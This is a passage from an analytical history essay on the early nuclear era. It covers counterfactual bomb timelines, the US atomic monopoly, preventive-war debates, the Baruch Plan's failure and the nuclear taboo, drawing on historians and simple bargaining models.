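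Holloway disagrees with Walker less than he seems to. He stresses that physicists in several countries were independently following the same lines of research, and he thinks Soviet scientists could have built a bomb without spies, though more slowly. But he also describes a Soviet project that was still laboratory work in May 1945 and became a priority only after Hiroshima, so its urgency came from the American bomb.

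The British project is the stronger reason to doubt a long delay. In the late summer of 1941 Winston Churchill decided to build a bomb on the basis of the MAUD report, before the United States had fully committed to one. The decision relied on a very optimistic cost estimate. Ord notes that the report priced a plant making ten uranium bombs a year at $20 million, while the American uranium plants cost more than forty times that. Britain could hardly have paid for such plants during the war, and it did not test a bomb until 1952, after its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Still, a British project would probably have survived in some form, and Cairncross would have reported on it. *Bomb geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, traces the Kremlin's interest in a bomb to intelligence about the British and American projects together, so the British project alone might have been enough to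 start the Soviet one.

In this world, at least two governments would have left the war with a small programme and a good idea of how little material a bomb needs. The date of the first bomb would have depended on when one of them began a crash programme. One that began with the Berlin blockade in June 1948 would have produced a bomb in about 1951 at the American wartime pace, or 1952 at the Soviet pace. If it had begun with the Korean War in June 1950, the dates would have been 1953 and 1954. Stalin died in 1953, in the middle of this range. The delay would have been six to nine years, which is nearer to the ten-year case than the one-year case in the earlier calculation of whether the wartime race was worth running.

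But the start dates are uncertain. Holloway argues that the bomb helped break up the wartime alliance, because Stalin took a harder line to show that he would not be intimidated. Without the bomb, there might have been no Berlin blockade in 1948, or the Cold War might have been milder and given neither side a reason to hurry. But the quarrel over Poland and Germany might still have given them one.

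Some people expect that a delayed bomb would have reached several countries at about the same time, because technical progress makes a difficult weapon cheaper every year. They have a point. All five wartime powers were working on reactors before they knew that reactors would make plutonium, so research on atomic power would have supplied one route to the bomb. After the war, small teams also perfected the gas centrifuge, which Ord calls about fifty times more efficient than other ways of separating uranium. If the first bomb had come after the cheap centrifuge, more governments could have afforded one.

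The actual dates give less support to the idea that countries would have got the bomb at the same time. The first five nuclear powers tested in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the last four already knew that a bomb would work. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* argues that after 1945 only the Soviet Union had both the motive and the resources to follow the United States. If the United States had started at the same time as the others, two or perhaps three countries would probably have got the bomb within a few years of each other.

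### Would a later bomb have been safer?

The case that the bomb would have been safer if it had arrived later rests mostly on Khrushchev. When officials first briefed him on nuclear weapons in September 1953 and showed him a film of their effects, he could not sleep until he decided that nobody could use them. Soviet foreign policy became more conciliatory after Stalin, and by 1955 Soviet and Western scientists were meeting openly in Geneva.

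Khrushchev also made nuclear threats over Berlin and put missiles in Cuba. The colleagues who removed him in 1964 accused him of taking the world to the brink of war three times. The film that shocked him in 1953 was a product of years of nuclear testing. If the first bomb had still been a year or two away, he would have had no such film, and the physicists who warned the Soviet leadership in 1954 that a nuclear war could end all life would have had much less evidence. Beria, who ran the nuclear programme, might have succeeded Stalin instead.

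A later bomb would also have left less time before long-range missiles arrived. The Soviet Union invested heavily in rockets straight after the war. Governments had more than a decade with nuclear-armed bombers before these missiles shortened the warning of an attack. If the first bomb had come in 1954, they would have had about five years. This argument is weaker if the missiles would also have been delayed, which is possible because few governments would have paid for an intercontinental rocket to carry a tonne of ordinary explosive.

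Tetlock and Belkin's six tests show where each imagined history is weak.

| Test | Soviet Union first | Nobody before the 1950s |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Poor: a lead of months and a lead of years are different worlds | Fair: no American crash programme in 1942 |
| Consistency | Poor: without an American bomb, Stalin has less to copy and less reason to hurry | Fair: but the Cold War may change too |
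| Smallest rewrite | Poor: needs several changes at once | Good for a delay of a few years, worse for ten |
| Theory | No settled account of how a dictator uses a nuclear monopoly | Theories disagree on whether delay helps |
| Statistical patterns | Little to go on; the Soviets did test a missile first | First tests came three to eight years apart, against simultaneous arrival |
| Testable implications | Implies that warnings alone would move Stalin; in 1945 they did not | Implies that states would start without a rival's bomb; Britain did |

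A delay of several years passes most of these tests, so it is reasonable to conclude that the Manhattan Project made the bomb come earlier and that some government would have built one anyway. A Soviet bomb well ahead of the American one fails too many of them to support the case for American first possession much. Claims about how much safer the world would have been with a delay are much weaker, because they depend on Stalin dying before anybody finished a bomb, Khrushchev succeeding him, and Khrushchev fearing a weapon he had never seen used.

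## What did the United States do with its four-year monopoly?

In April 1945, three months before the first test, Groves wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that if the United States kept its lead in atomic weapons, "its future will be much safer" and the chances of peace much better. During its monopoly, the country built few bombs at first, kept them in civilian hands, and rejected proposals to attack the Soviet Union before the lead ran out. Whether this was restraint depends partly on what the bombs could have achieved.

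### The arsenal

The official count comes from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993).

| Year | Bombs in stockpile | Built that year | Total yield (million tons of TNT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4.19 |

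Carnegie Quarterly's figure of 56 bombs for 1948 matches the number built by then, including six the government had retired. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures, rising from 6 in 1945 to 235 in 1949. These should not be mixed with the official figures, which are safer to rely on.

Production was slow partly because the wartime plants were wearing out. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, an official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, long use had swollen the graphite in the Hanford reactors and bent the tubes that held the uranium. The Army shut down the oldest reactor early in 1946 and ran the other two at reduced power.

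On 3 April 1947 David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, took a report on all this to the White House. The number of usable bombs was so secret that the typed report left it blank, and Lilienthal gave the figure aloud. It was probably about seven. None was ready for use, and the civilian teams that knew how to assemble them had broken up. Truman was visibly shocked. Two weeks later Lilienthal noted in *Memorandum by the Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* that he had also told the president that many of the weapons were of untested types.

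The United States also had limited means of delivering its bombs. According to *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013), the first aircraft to carry them was the B-29, which held a single bomb, and early in 1948 only one bomber group had B-29s with the necessary modifications. A team of 39 people needed two days to assemble one bomb. When tension over Berlin rose that March, the only trained team was in the Pacific for a nuclear test. Sandboxx, a military news site, puts the combat radius of a B-29 with an atomic bomb at about 1,500 miles, so an attack on Moscow would have had to start from Britain or somewhere closer. The intercontinental B-36 was not fully operational until 1951.

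Early war plans called for far more bombs than existed. In January 1946 planners proposed dropping 196 on 20 Soviet cities, when the United States had nine at most. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports a later estimate that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400. By early 1949 the plan, called Trojan, was more realistic, with 133 bombs for 70 cities, including eight for Moscow. All the plans assumed that the Soviet Union would start the war by invading its neighbours and would overrun most of Western Europe, and that the fighting would last at least three years.

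In May 1949 a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* that Trojan would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent if every bomb reached its target. It concluded that this would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender and would probably make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East, though it would later run short of fuel. The committee nevertheless favoured using the bombs early, because nothing else could do so much damage so fast. According to Holloway, the Joint Chiefs' next war plan, Offtackle, incorporated the finding that bombing alone would not win a war.

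### Who controlled the bombs

On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express authority. In *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), Wellerstein argues that Truman had probably not understood that Hiroshima was a city full of civilians, and that the shock of learning this explains why he kept such tight control of the weapon afterwards.

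Congress then transferred control of the bombs from the Army to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) names Senator Brien McMahon as the Act's main author. The Act also required the president to decide, at least once a year, how many weapons to make.

In July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, the military asked for custody of the atomic bombs. Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. That September he approved a policy under which the armed forces would prepare for atomic war but only the president could order it. He also told his defence secretary, James Forrestal, that he would use the bomb again if he had to. Civilian custody reduced the chance that an officer would start a nuclear war without orders, at least until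 later presidents delegated some of the authority to use the bomb to commanders, but Truman could still have started one himself.

This control kept information from officials who needed it. McMahon complained in 1949 that hardly anybody in government knew whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". Intelligence officers estimating how far the Soviet army could advance did not know the scale or timing of the planned atomic attacks, so they had to leave the attacks out. The Soviet Union also kept its early bombs in civilian custody. The industrial ministry that made them held them, and Stalin did not trust his generals with them.

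### The case for striking first

A country starts a preventive war because it expects its enemy to be stronger later. Pre-emption is an attack on an enemy who seems about to attack. *Historical Trends on Preemption (2008)*, a paper in the Pentagon's public reading room, suggests that much of this distinction comes from a moral preference for peace, not from a difference in analysis.

Groves came close to recommending preventive war in January 1946, when he wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then in opposition, told the American ambassador in London that the West should threaten to raze Soviet cities unless the Soviets left Berlin and eastern Germany. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic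 energy, and he expected Moscow to give in. The mathematician John von Neumann, a government adviser, reportedly wanted to bomb the Soviet Union at once. Gwern writes in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* that this plan could in theory have preserved American nuclear supremacy but was never going to happen. The Harmon committee's estimates make it doubtful that the plan could have worked in the 1940s even if it had been tried.

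The idea of striking first was widespread in government, but the military historian Gian Gentile found that leaders were often cryptic about it because it offended a strong American ideal. The political scientists and historians who have studied the question differ mainly in emphasis. Buhite and Hamel's *War for Peace* (1990) follows the discussion from 1945 to 1955. Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"?* (1988) puts the most serious phase after the Soviet test, when officials could see that their advantage would not last. Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) examines why the United States did so little with its monopoly.

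The argument about preventive war became public in August 1950, two months into the Korean War. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel peace. The State Department disavowed the speech. Days later the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, head of its Air War College, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. On 1 September Truman told the country that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries".

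The secret reasoning was partly practical. NSC 68, a policy paper that officials wrote for Truman in April 1950, called a surprise attack on the Soviet Union repugnant to many Americans. It also argued that the attack would fail, since the Soviet Union would not surrender and could still take most of Europe and Asia. Because the paper rejected an attack on both grounds, it does not show which would have been enough alone.

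Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, went further both in considering preventive war and in rejecting it. That September he wrote to his secretary of state that if the arms race became unbearable, the government might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best available moment. In 1954 a planning group for the Joint Chiefs raised the possibility of deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet forces grew stronger. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, objected that this was contrary to the country's founding principles. Eisenhower objected on more practical grounds, asking senior officers what they would do with victory when everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok lay in ruins without a government. At the end of the year he approved a policy that rejected preventive war outright.

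### When preventive war pays

Fearon modeled this temptation in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Powell developed the model in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). A simplified version follows.

Suppose that the things in dispute between the two countries are worth 1 today and *W* over all later years. By fighting now, the United States would win a share *p* of everything, at a cost of *c*. War is therefore worth

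*p*(1 + *W*) − *c*.

If it waits, the Soviet Union gets the bomb, and from then on the United States can get only a smaller share, *q*. The Soviet Union can try to buy peace by conceding today's stakes, but it cannot give away more than all of them, which is worth 1. Peace is worth at most

1 + *qW*.

So war now is the better choice for the United States if

(*p* − *q*)*W* > (1 − *p*) + *c*.

The left side is what the United States expects to lose as its relative power falls. The right side is the most the Soviet Union can concede today, minus what the Americans would win by fighting, plus the cost of the war. Stalin could not solve the problem by promising to be generous later, because nothing would hold him to the promise once he had the bomb. Powell's main result is that a large, fast shift in power causes this problem. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can concede enough each year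 to make up for the other state's loss that year.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the size of the arsenal matters. Let *W* be 10 and *q* 50 per cent. If the United States would win 70 per cent of the stakes by fighting, the left side is 2 and war is worthwhile only if *c* is below 1.7. If a smaller arsenal reduces *p* to 60 per cent, the limit on *c* drops to 0.6. Suppose Western Europe made up half of the stakes. Losing it to the Soviet army for three years would add 1.5 to *c* before counting any deaths. That alone rules out war with the smaller arsenal and nearly does so with the larger one.

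The United States also seems to have had no reason to hurry under the model, which applies to a country whose power is about to fall. American nuclear power was rising, from 13 bombs in 1947 to 170 in 1949. According to Gosling, an official committee estimated in June 1945 that the United States led the Soviet Union by three to ten years. In 1949 officials still did not expect a Soviet bomb before 1953. A government that believed this had good reason to put off the decision, and the Soviet test came before it had to decide.

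Debs and Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), add that a rising state chooses whether to arm. If its rival can see the effort and would gain more from stopping it than it would lose in a war, the threat of attack should deter the state from arming. Stalin put hundreds of thousands of people to work on the bomb while the United States had a monopoly. Either he thought the United States had too much to lose from an attack to be likely to launch one, or he thought going without the bomb was more dangerous than risking an attack.

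### Did the monopoly win concessions?

American leaders hoped the bomb would help them win concessions from the Soviet Union. In June 1945 Truman and Stimson discussed what they might get from the Soviets in return for technical information. Alperovitz argued in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) that Truman delayed the Potsdam conference until the bomb was ready and used the weapon largely to make the Soviets easier to deal with in Europe. The historian Barton Bernstein answered that officials welcomed this advantage but would have bombed Japan without it. Bernstein's view fits the evidence better, since the project had been aimed at military use from early on.

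The results are largely undisputed. At the London conference of foreign ministers in September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes expected the bomb to make Vyacheslav Molotov, his Soviet counterpart, more cooperative. Molotov joked about the bomb and conceded nothing. By the end of 1948 communist governments ruled Poland, Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Truman later claimed that an ultimatum from him had driven Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946, but historians have found no such document.

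The Berlin blockade is the hardest case to interpret. In July 1948 the United States sent B-29s to Britain, and the press took them for atomic bombers. None of them could carry an atomic bomb, and the first that could arrived in July 1949, two months after the blockade ended. The monopoly did not prevent the blockade. It may have helped persuade Stalin not to shoot at the airlift's planes, though he had other reasons to avoid a war with the United States.

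*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), by Sechser and Fuhrmann, covers more than 200 threats that governments made between 1918 and 2001 to force another country to do something. Threats from nuclear states worked about 20 per cent of the time, against about 32 per cent for other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a nuclear threat over a limited dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would harm the state that made it far more than winning the dispute would benefit it. The comparison is imperfect because the data leave out successes in which a country gave in before it was explicitly threatened, and because nuclear states may pick harder fights.

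The monopoly may have done more for American confidence. The United States cut its army after 1945 but still promised in 1949 to defend Western Europe, a promise that would have been much riskier without the bomb.

### Restraint or weakness?

The weakness of the American arsenal is enough to explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1948. Almost any government with a dozen unassembled bombs and a tired public would have hesitated, so these years provide little evidence about American character.

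The early 1950s are a better test. By 1953 the United States had 1,169 bombs, and the Soviet Union had perhaps 120 and few means of reaching America. Military weakness explains less by then, and Eisenhower still decided against war. General Anderson's suspension for wanting to use the bomb is also some evidence that the United States was not merely waiting until it had enough of them. But the Soviets could by then have destroyed cities in Western Europe, and Eisenhower's doubts about governing a ruined continent would have applied however many bombs he had. The evidence supports the modest claim that American leaders did not want to start a nuclear war and had institutions that made it hard for others to start one for them, but they were willing to plan one that would kill millions in 70 cities if the Soviet Union attacked first.

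Gwern asks what the leaders of the Manhattan Project meant to do once they had won the race ("then what?"). The American monopoly was going to end unless the United States fought to keep it. According to a 1946 official paper in the State Department's published records, American pre-eminence "will wane with the passage of time", so Washington should use it to bring atomic weapons under international control before other countries had any.

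## Could the monopoly have been exchanged for international control?

Proposals to trade the American lead for an agreement on international control began before the bomb was built. International control meant placing dangerous nuclear materials and plants under an international body instead of national governments. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) traced the idea through official papers and historians' work, with future agreements on artificial intelligence in mind. They concluded that international control faced too many obstacles for any single mistake to explain its failure.

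### From Bohr to Stimson

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. He wanted them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start talks on control before the weapon existed. His memorandum for Roosevelt warned of an arms race and asked for a full exchange of information and some "guarantee of common security". It did not explain who would check that governments kept their word, or what would happen to the plants and bombs they already had. Bohr left the meeting thinking he had made an impression, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, he mainly came across as a possible security risk.

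Telling Moscow about the bomb project in 1944 might have built some trust, and it would have revealed less than Roosevelt supposed, since Soviet spies were already reporting on the project. But Stalin gave the bomb little priority before Hiroshima, so he probably would not have negotiated seriously in response.

Stimson came to the idea slowly. In December 1944, and still in July 1945, he wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise its domestic rule in return for atomic information. By September he had dropped that condition and was more worried about the bomb. Just before he retired, he proposed to the cabinet that the Soviets give up atomic weapons work, while the West shared the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promised not to use the bomb. The proposal included no inspections or penalties, and some of his colleagues thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb.

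Byrnes became interested in international control after he found that the bomb was not winning him concessions. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, gave him the first detailed scheme. Countries would begin by sharing basic science, then admit inspectors, and the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. In Moscow that December, Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission to study the problem.

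### How control would have worked

In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which passed the work to Lilienthal, Oppenheimer and three company executives as consultants. After seven weeks, they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

The consultants set out to design an inspection system and decided unanimously that inspection could not work by itself. Making fuel for power stations and making explosive for bombs involve much of the same process, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended. They could not look for a secret factory that used a principle unknown to them. A single uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors to check people as well as meters, and few able scientists would want such a dreary job. Mutual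 suspicion would also give each government a reason to cheat before the others did.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed moving the dangerous work from national governments to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own the uranium mines, run the plants that made fissionable material (the explosive part of a bomb) and do all research on atomic explosives. Nations could still do other research and run the safer kinds of reactor, under licence and inspection. The plan was practical because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so anyone who wanted a bomb would have to start with it.

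Inspection would then become much simpler. If only the Authority could lawfully run a plutonium plant, inspectors who found anyone else running one would not need to prove what it was for. The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. A government could still seize the plants on its territory, but everyone would see it happen. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, estimated that a government might build a bomb within 12 months of such a seizure.

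The plan's one serious technical flaw was its reliance on "denaturing". The consultants thought that mixing in another isotope (a form of the same element with a different weight) would make reactor fuel very hard to turn into a bomb. Other scientists soon criticized this as impractical, as did Groves, who had signed the letter that sent the report to Byrnes. The critics turned out to be right. Without denaturing, the Authority would have had to keep many more power reactors under its own control.

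### Who took the risk, and when

Control could not begin everywhere at once, so the order of the steps mattered. The consultants put raw materials first and left most of the remaining timetable to negotiation. The table shows the most natural reading of their plan.

| Step | The Soviet Union would give up | The United States would give up | Who loses most if the plan collapses here |
|---|---|---|---|
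| Talks at the United Nations | Almost nothing | Some secret theory, which might save a capable rival up to a year | The United States, slightly |
| Control of raw materials | Secrecy about its uranium, and its closed borders | Secrecy about its own ore | The Soviet Union, because American bombs remain |
| Transfer of plants | Its own route to a bomb | Its plants and technical knowledge | Both, though many of the plants stay on American soil |
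| Transfer or disposal of bombs | Any remaining claim to a bomb of its own | Its bombs and its weapons laboratory | The United States, if the Soviets have a hidden programme |

The early risk for the Soviet Union was severe. American war planners had great difficulty finding Soviet targets, and a survey of uranium mines and atomic plants would have given them much of the target information they lacked.

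*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* openly acknowledged the American advantage, stating that if the plan broke down during the transition, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". It also set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. The report held that the timetable affected only whether other countries would accept the plan, not how secure the plan would be. That was correct as a matter of engineering, but Moscow objected to the timetable more than to any other part of the plan.

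### Baruch and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work and changed the plan. OSTI's *International Control*, an official American history, lists only one major change, the addition of penalties. Zaidi and Dafoe think his version was more hawkish overall and more favorable to private mining companies. They also object that it put a survey of Soviet resources first, but the Acheson-Lilienthal report had already put raw materials first, so the penalties were the larger difference.

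In his speech of 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. The five permanent members of the Security Council could not escape punishment by using their veto, which lets any one of them block a decision by voting against it. Bomb-making would stop only after control was working and penalties were in place. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the American stockpile would be removed only after proof that no other state could build a bomb.

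Baruch wanted to remove the veto to allow a quick response, since a country that seized a plant might have a bomb before diplomats had finished arguing. But if a great power broke the treaty, the only real punishment was war, which the other countries could wage without the Council's permission. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made this objection at the time. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates who had warmly applauded the speech were privately calling the clause "unrealistic". The clause added little to American security, and it asked the Soviet Union to give up its main protection in an organisation where the United States and its allies had most of the votes.

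Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with the opposite order of steps. According to Papers Past's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that week, he proposed that governments ban atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. Only the United States had any stocks, so it would have borne nearly all the risk, with no means of knowing whether Soviet work had stopped. At the end of July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

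The Soviet position softened that autumn, at least on paper. Holloway describes the cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the delegation, warned Molotov and Beria that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose any kind of verification. On 7 November Molotov asked Stalin to let him propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. But these bodies would have been part of the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

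At the end of December, the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but Holloway places it in the commission, which produced the report. The Soviet veto in the Council meant the plan could go no further. By the middle of 1947, even Oppenheimer was urging the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

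### Why it failed

One explanation is that Stalin would have rejected any deal. He had begun a crash programme in August 1945, he did not want foreign inspectors in the country, and he apparently did not fear an arms race. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Gromyko was recalling this in old age, but it fits how much Stalin spent on the bomb. Holloway reads the 1946 cables as an effort to weaken the American position while presenting a reasonable alternative, not as evidence that Stalin wanted an agreement. The cables are less useful for judging how he would have answered a better offer, because he never received one.

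A second explanation is that the American terms were at fault. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained to Truman in July 1946 that the Soviet Union held only two cards, secrecy about its progress and secrecy about its uranium, and that the Americans were asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Baruch and his advisers preferred no agreement to one that required larger concessions, and Zaidi and Dafoe report that by the middle of 1946 the administration was negotiating only for propaganda. Still, American officials were acting rationally, because disarming first, as Gromyko asked, would have meant trusting a government that was secretly building a bomb.

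Others blame secrecy and domestic politics. Groves told officials that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. He was counting partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, so few people could check his reasoning. In 1944 Bush and James Conant, another senior science official, had told Stimson that a rival could catch up within four years. An example with invented numbers shows how much this mattered. Let each remaining year of monopoly be worth 1 to the United States, and let lasting international control be worth 50, with a 20 per cent chance of success. Giving up the monopoly at once is worthwhile if

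0.2 × 50 > remaining years of monopoly.

The left side is 10, so the exchange makes sense if the monopoly will last four years but looks foolish if it will last twenty.

Domestic politics helps to explain why the American offer was so cautious, though it does not show that Stalin would have accepted a bolder one. Byrnes offended powerful senators by leaving them out of his diplomacy. News of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 turned the public against sharing anything, and the scientists who supported international control spent much of that year fighting over who would run atomic energy at home.

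Zaidi and Dafoe give most weight to the problem that inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have exposed Soviet plants to attack, which better diplomacy could not have changed. They think only very different circumstances could have produced an agreement, such as Stalin's death in 1945, a Soviet Union content to be a junior power, or rough equality in both nuclear and conventional forces. They admit that historians know much less about the Soviet side than about the American side.

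### Did being first help?

The monopoly had advantages for advocates of international control. In 1946 only the United States had bombs to give up, and it had very few. It also proposed international ownership of the entire atomic industry, including its own plants. Stalin seems unlikely to have made the same offer if he had been first.

But the monopoly also made the offer hard to accept. The Americans would keep their experience even after they gave up their bombs, while Soviet scientists would have to stop before they had built one. Until the last step, Moscow would have had trouble telling a sincere plan for control from a plan to make the American lead permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that two equal powers might have found fair terms more easily, but equality in 1946 would have required a Soviet bomb, which would have left two arsenals to dismantle.

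Truman could have made the offer more believable by stopping bomb production during the talks. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, had asked why the plan let the Americans keep making bombs for most of the transition. American production was already slow, so a pause would have sacrificed very little. Stalin would have had trouble verifying it and might have dismissed it as a trick, but the United States would still have taken on some of the early risk.

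## Did Hiroshima and Nagasaki make later nuclear use less likely?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 9 August 1945. One explanation is that seeing two cities destroyed made governments unwilling to do so. Before the bombings, some Manhattan Project scientists expected them to have this effect. Others, who knew just as much about the weapon, thought that using it would destroy trust and start an arms race.

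### The argument in the summer of 1945

On 11 June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the refugee physicist James Franck, finished a report for the War Department on the bomb's political consequences. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that only distrust stood in the way of an agreement to prevent nuclear war, so it mattered a great deal how the world first learned of the bomb. A country that built the bomb in secret and released it without warning would struggle to convince anyone that it wanted the weapon abolished. The scientists proposed exploding one on a desert or barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. Army censors inked out a sentence expressing the fear that other nations would come to see the United States as a "nascent Germany".

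The Franck Report made a separate argument for readers who thought international control was hopeless. Using the bomb would prove that it worked and so start an arms race, which the United States had good reason to delay until it had a large stockpile. Franck and colleagues expected the race to be on by the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb, and other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. Stalin's crash programme and the Soviet test of 1949 bore out both forecasts. But the argument also counts against their own proposal to demonstrate the bomb on an uninhabited island, because that explosion would also have proved that it worked.

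Szilard, who sat on Franck's committee, tried to take the case to the president. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which he signed with 69 others, warned that a nation which set the precedent of using the bomb might be responsible for "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". The final version, dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. It was milder than an earlier draft, which had asked him not to use the bomb at all in that phase of the war. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the military never showed Truman the petition, and nobody told him about the idea of a demonstration.

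Edward Teller, the Hungarian physicist who later championed the hydrogen bomb, would not sign Szilard's petition. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) wrote that the only hope was to put the facts before the people, which might convince everybody that the next war would be fatal. For this purpose, he thought, "actual combat use might even be the best thing". He did not believe that an agreement could outlaw any one weapon, and he expected a decisive weapon to be used in any real conflict. Wellerstein (2012) points out in *Martian perspectives* that Teller sometimes claimed in later life to have opposed the bombing. In his memoirs, Teller concluded that the scientists should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and told Truman how to do it.

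Official advice was closer to Teller's letter. Arthur Compton, who forwarded Franck's report to Stimson, doubted that the world would make sacrifices for lasting security without a "military demonstration". Stimson then consulted a panel of four physicists. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) leaned towards the view that immediate use would improve international prospects, and could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. They may not have looked very hard for one. Replying to a friend who had written to him in August, Ernest Lawrence said he had debated the idea with the others for about ten minutes.

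Conant, the president of Harvard, had recommended aiming the bomb at a war plant surrounded by workers' houses. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *James Hershberg’s Interview*, Conant's biographer says that Conant, Oppenheimer and others reasoned that only the most terrible use possible would warn the world of nuclear war and persuade nations to give up enough sovereignty for international control. Hershberg leaves open whether they believed this or were rationalising something they could not stop.

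Conant's later conduct gives reason to doubt that he had much faith in the lesson. In November 1945 he told senators that fear of retaliation would not stop nations from attacking with the bomb, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Conant Raps Atom Secrecy* (1945). That autumn he asked Harvard's librarian how to copy and hide the written record of Western civilisation, which he thought had a good chance of being destroyed within ten to twenty years. When he publicly defended the bombings in 1947, he relied on military arguments, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Conant Warns of Atom War*.

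Neither side correctly predicted what followed. Teller and Conant hoped that a frightened world would give up war or accept international control, but it did neither. The arms race that Franck feared began about when he expected, but no country followed the precedent that worried Szilard by using nuclear weapons in a later war. So anyone who credits Hiroshima with the decades of non-use has to explain them by a mechanism that the scientists of 1945 did not describe.

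### From two bombings to a rule

Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) is the best-known attempt to explain how Hiroshima contributed to later restraint. A nuclear taboo is a widely shared moral rule against using nuclear weapons, as distinct from a judgement that using them would bring no advantage. Tannenwald argues that horror at Hiroshima did not create this rule by itself. Anti-nuclear campaigners, non-nuclear governments at the United Nations and Soviet propagandists all worked to set the bomb apart from other weapons, often against the wishes of American officials. At first, leaders mainly worried about the political consequences of breaking the taboo. Later, some came to believe that a civilised country simply did not use nuclear weapons.

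T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), prefers to call the record of non-use since 1945 a tradition rather than a taboo, because governments still plan and threaten nuclear attacks. He gives more weight to reputation. A leader who used the bomb would damage the country's standing and set an example for others, and the longer the record lasts, the more there is to lose by ending it. *Nuclear Counterintuition*, a historian's essay in The Montreal Review, similarly suggests that leaders feared reprisals but also saw that even the victors would become pariahs.

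In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), the economist Thomas Schelling returned to an argument he had been making since about 1960, which did not rest on morality or reputation alone. Enemies who want to limit a war without talking to each other need a limit that both can recognise. "No nuclear weapons" is such a limit, while "only small ones" or "only against troops" leaves each side guessing where the other will stop. A small atomic bomb may do no more damage than a large conventional raid, but the line is still worth keeping because the two sides might not find another.

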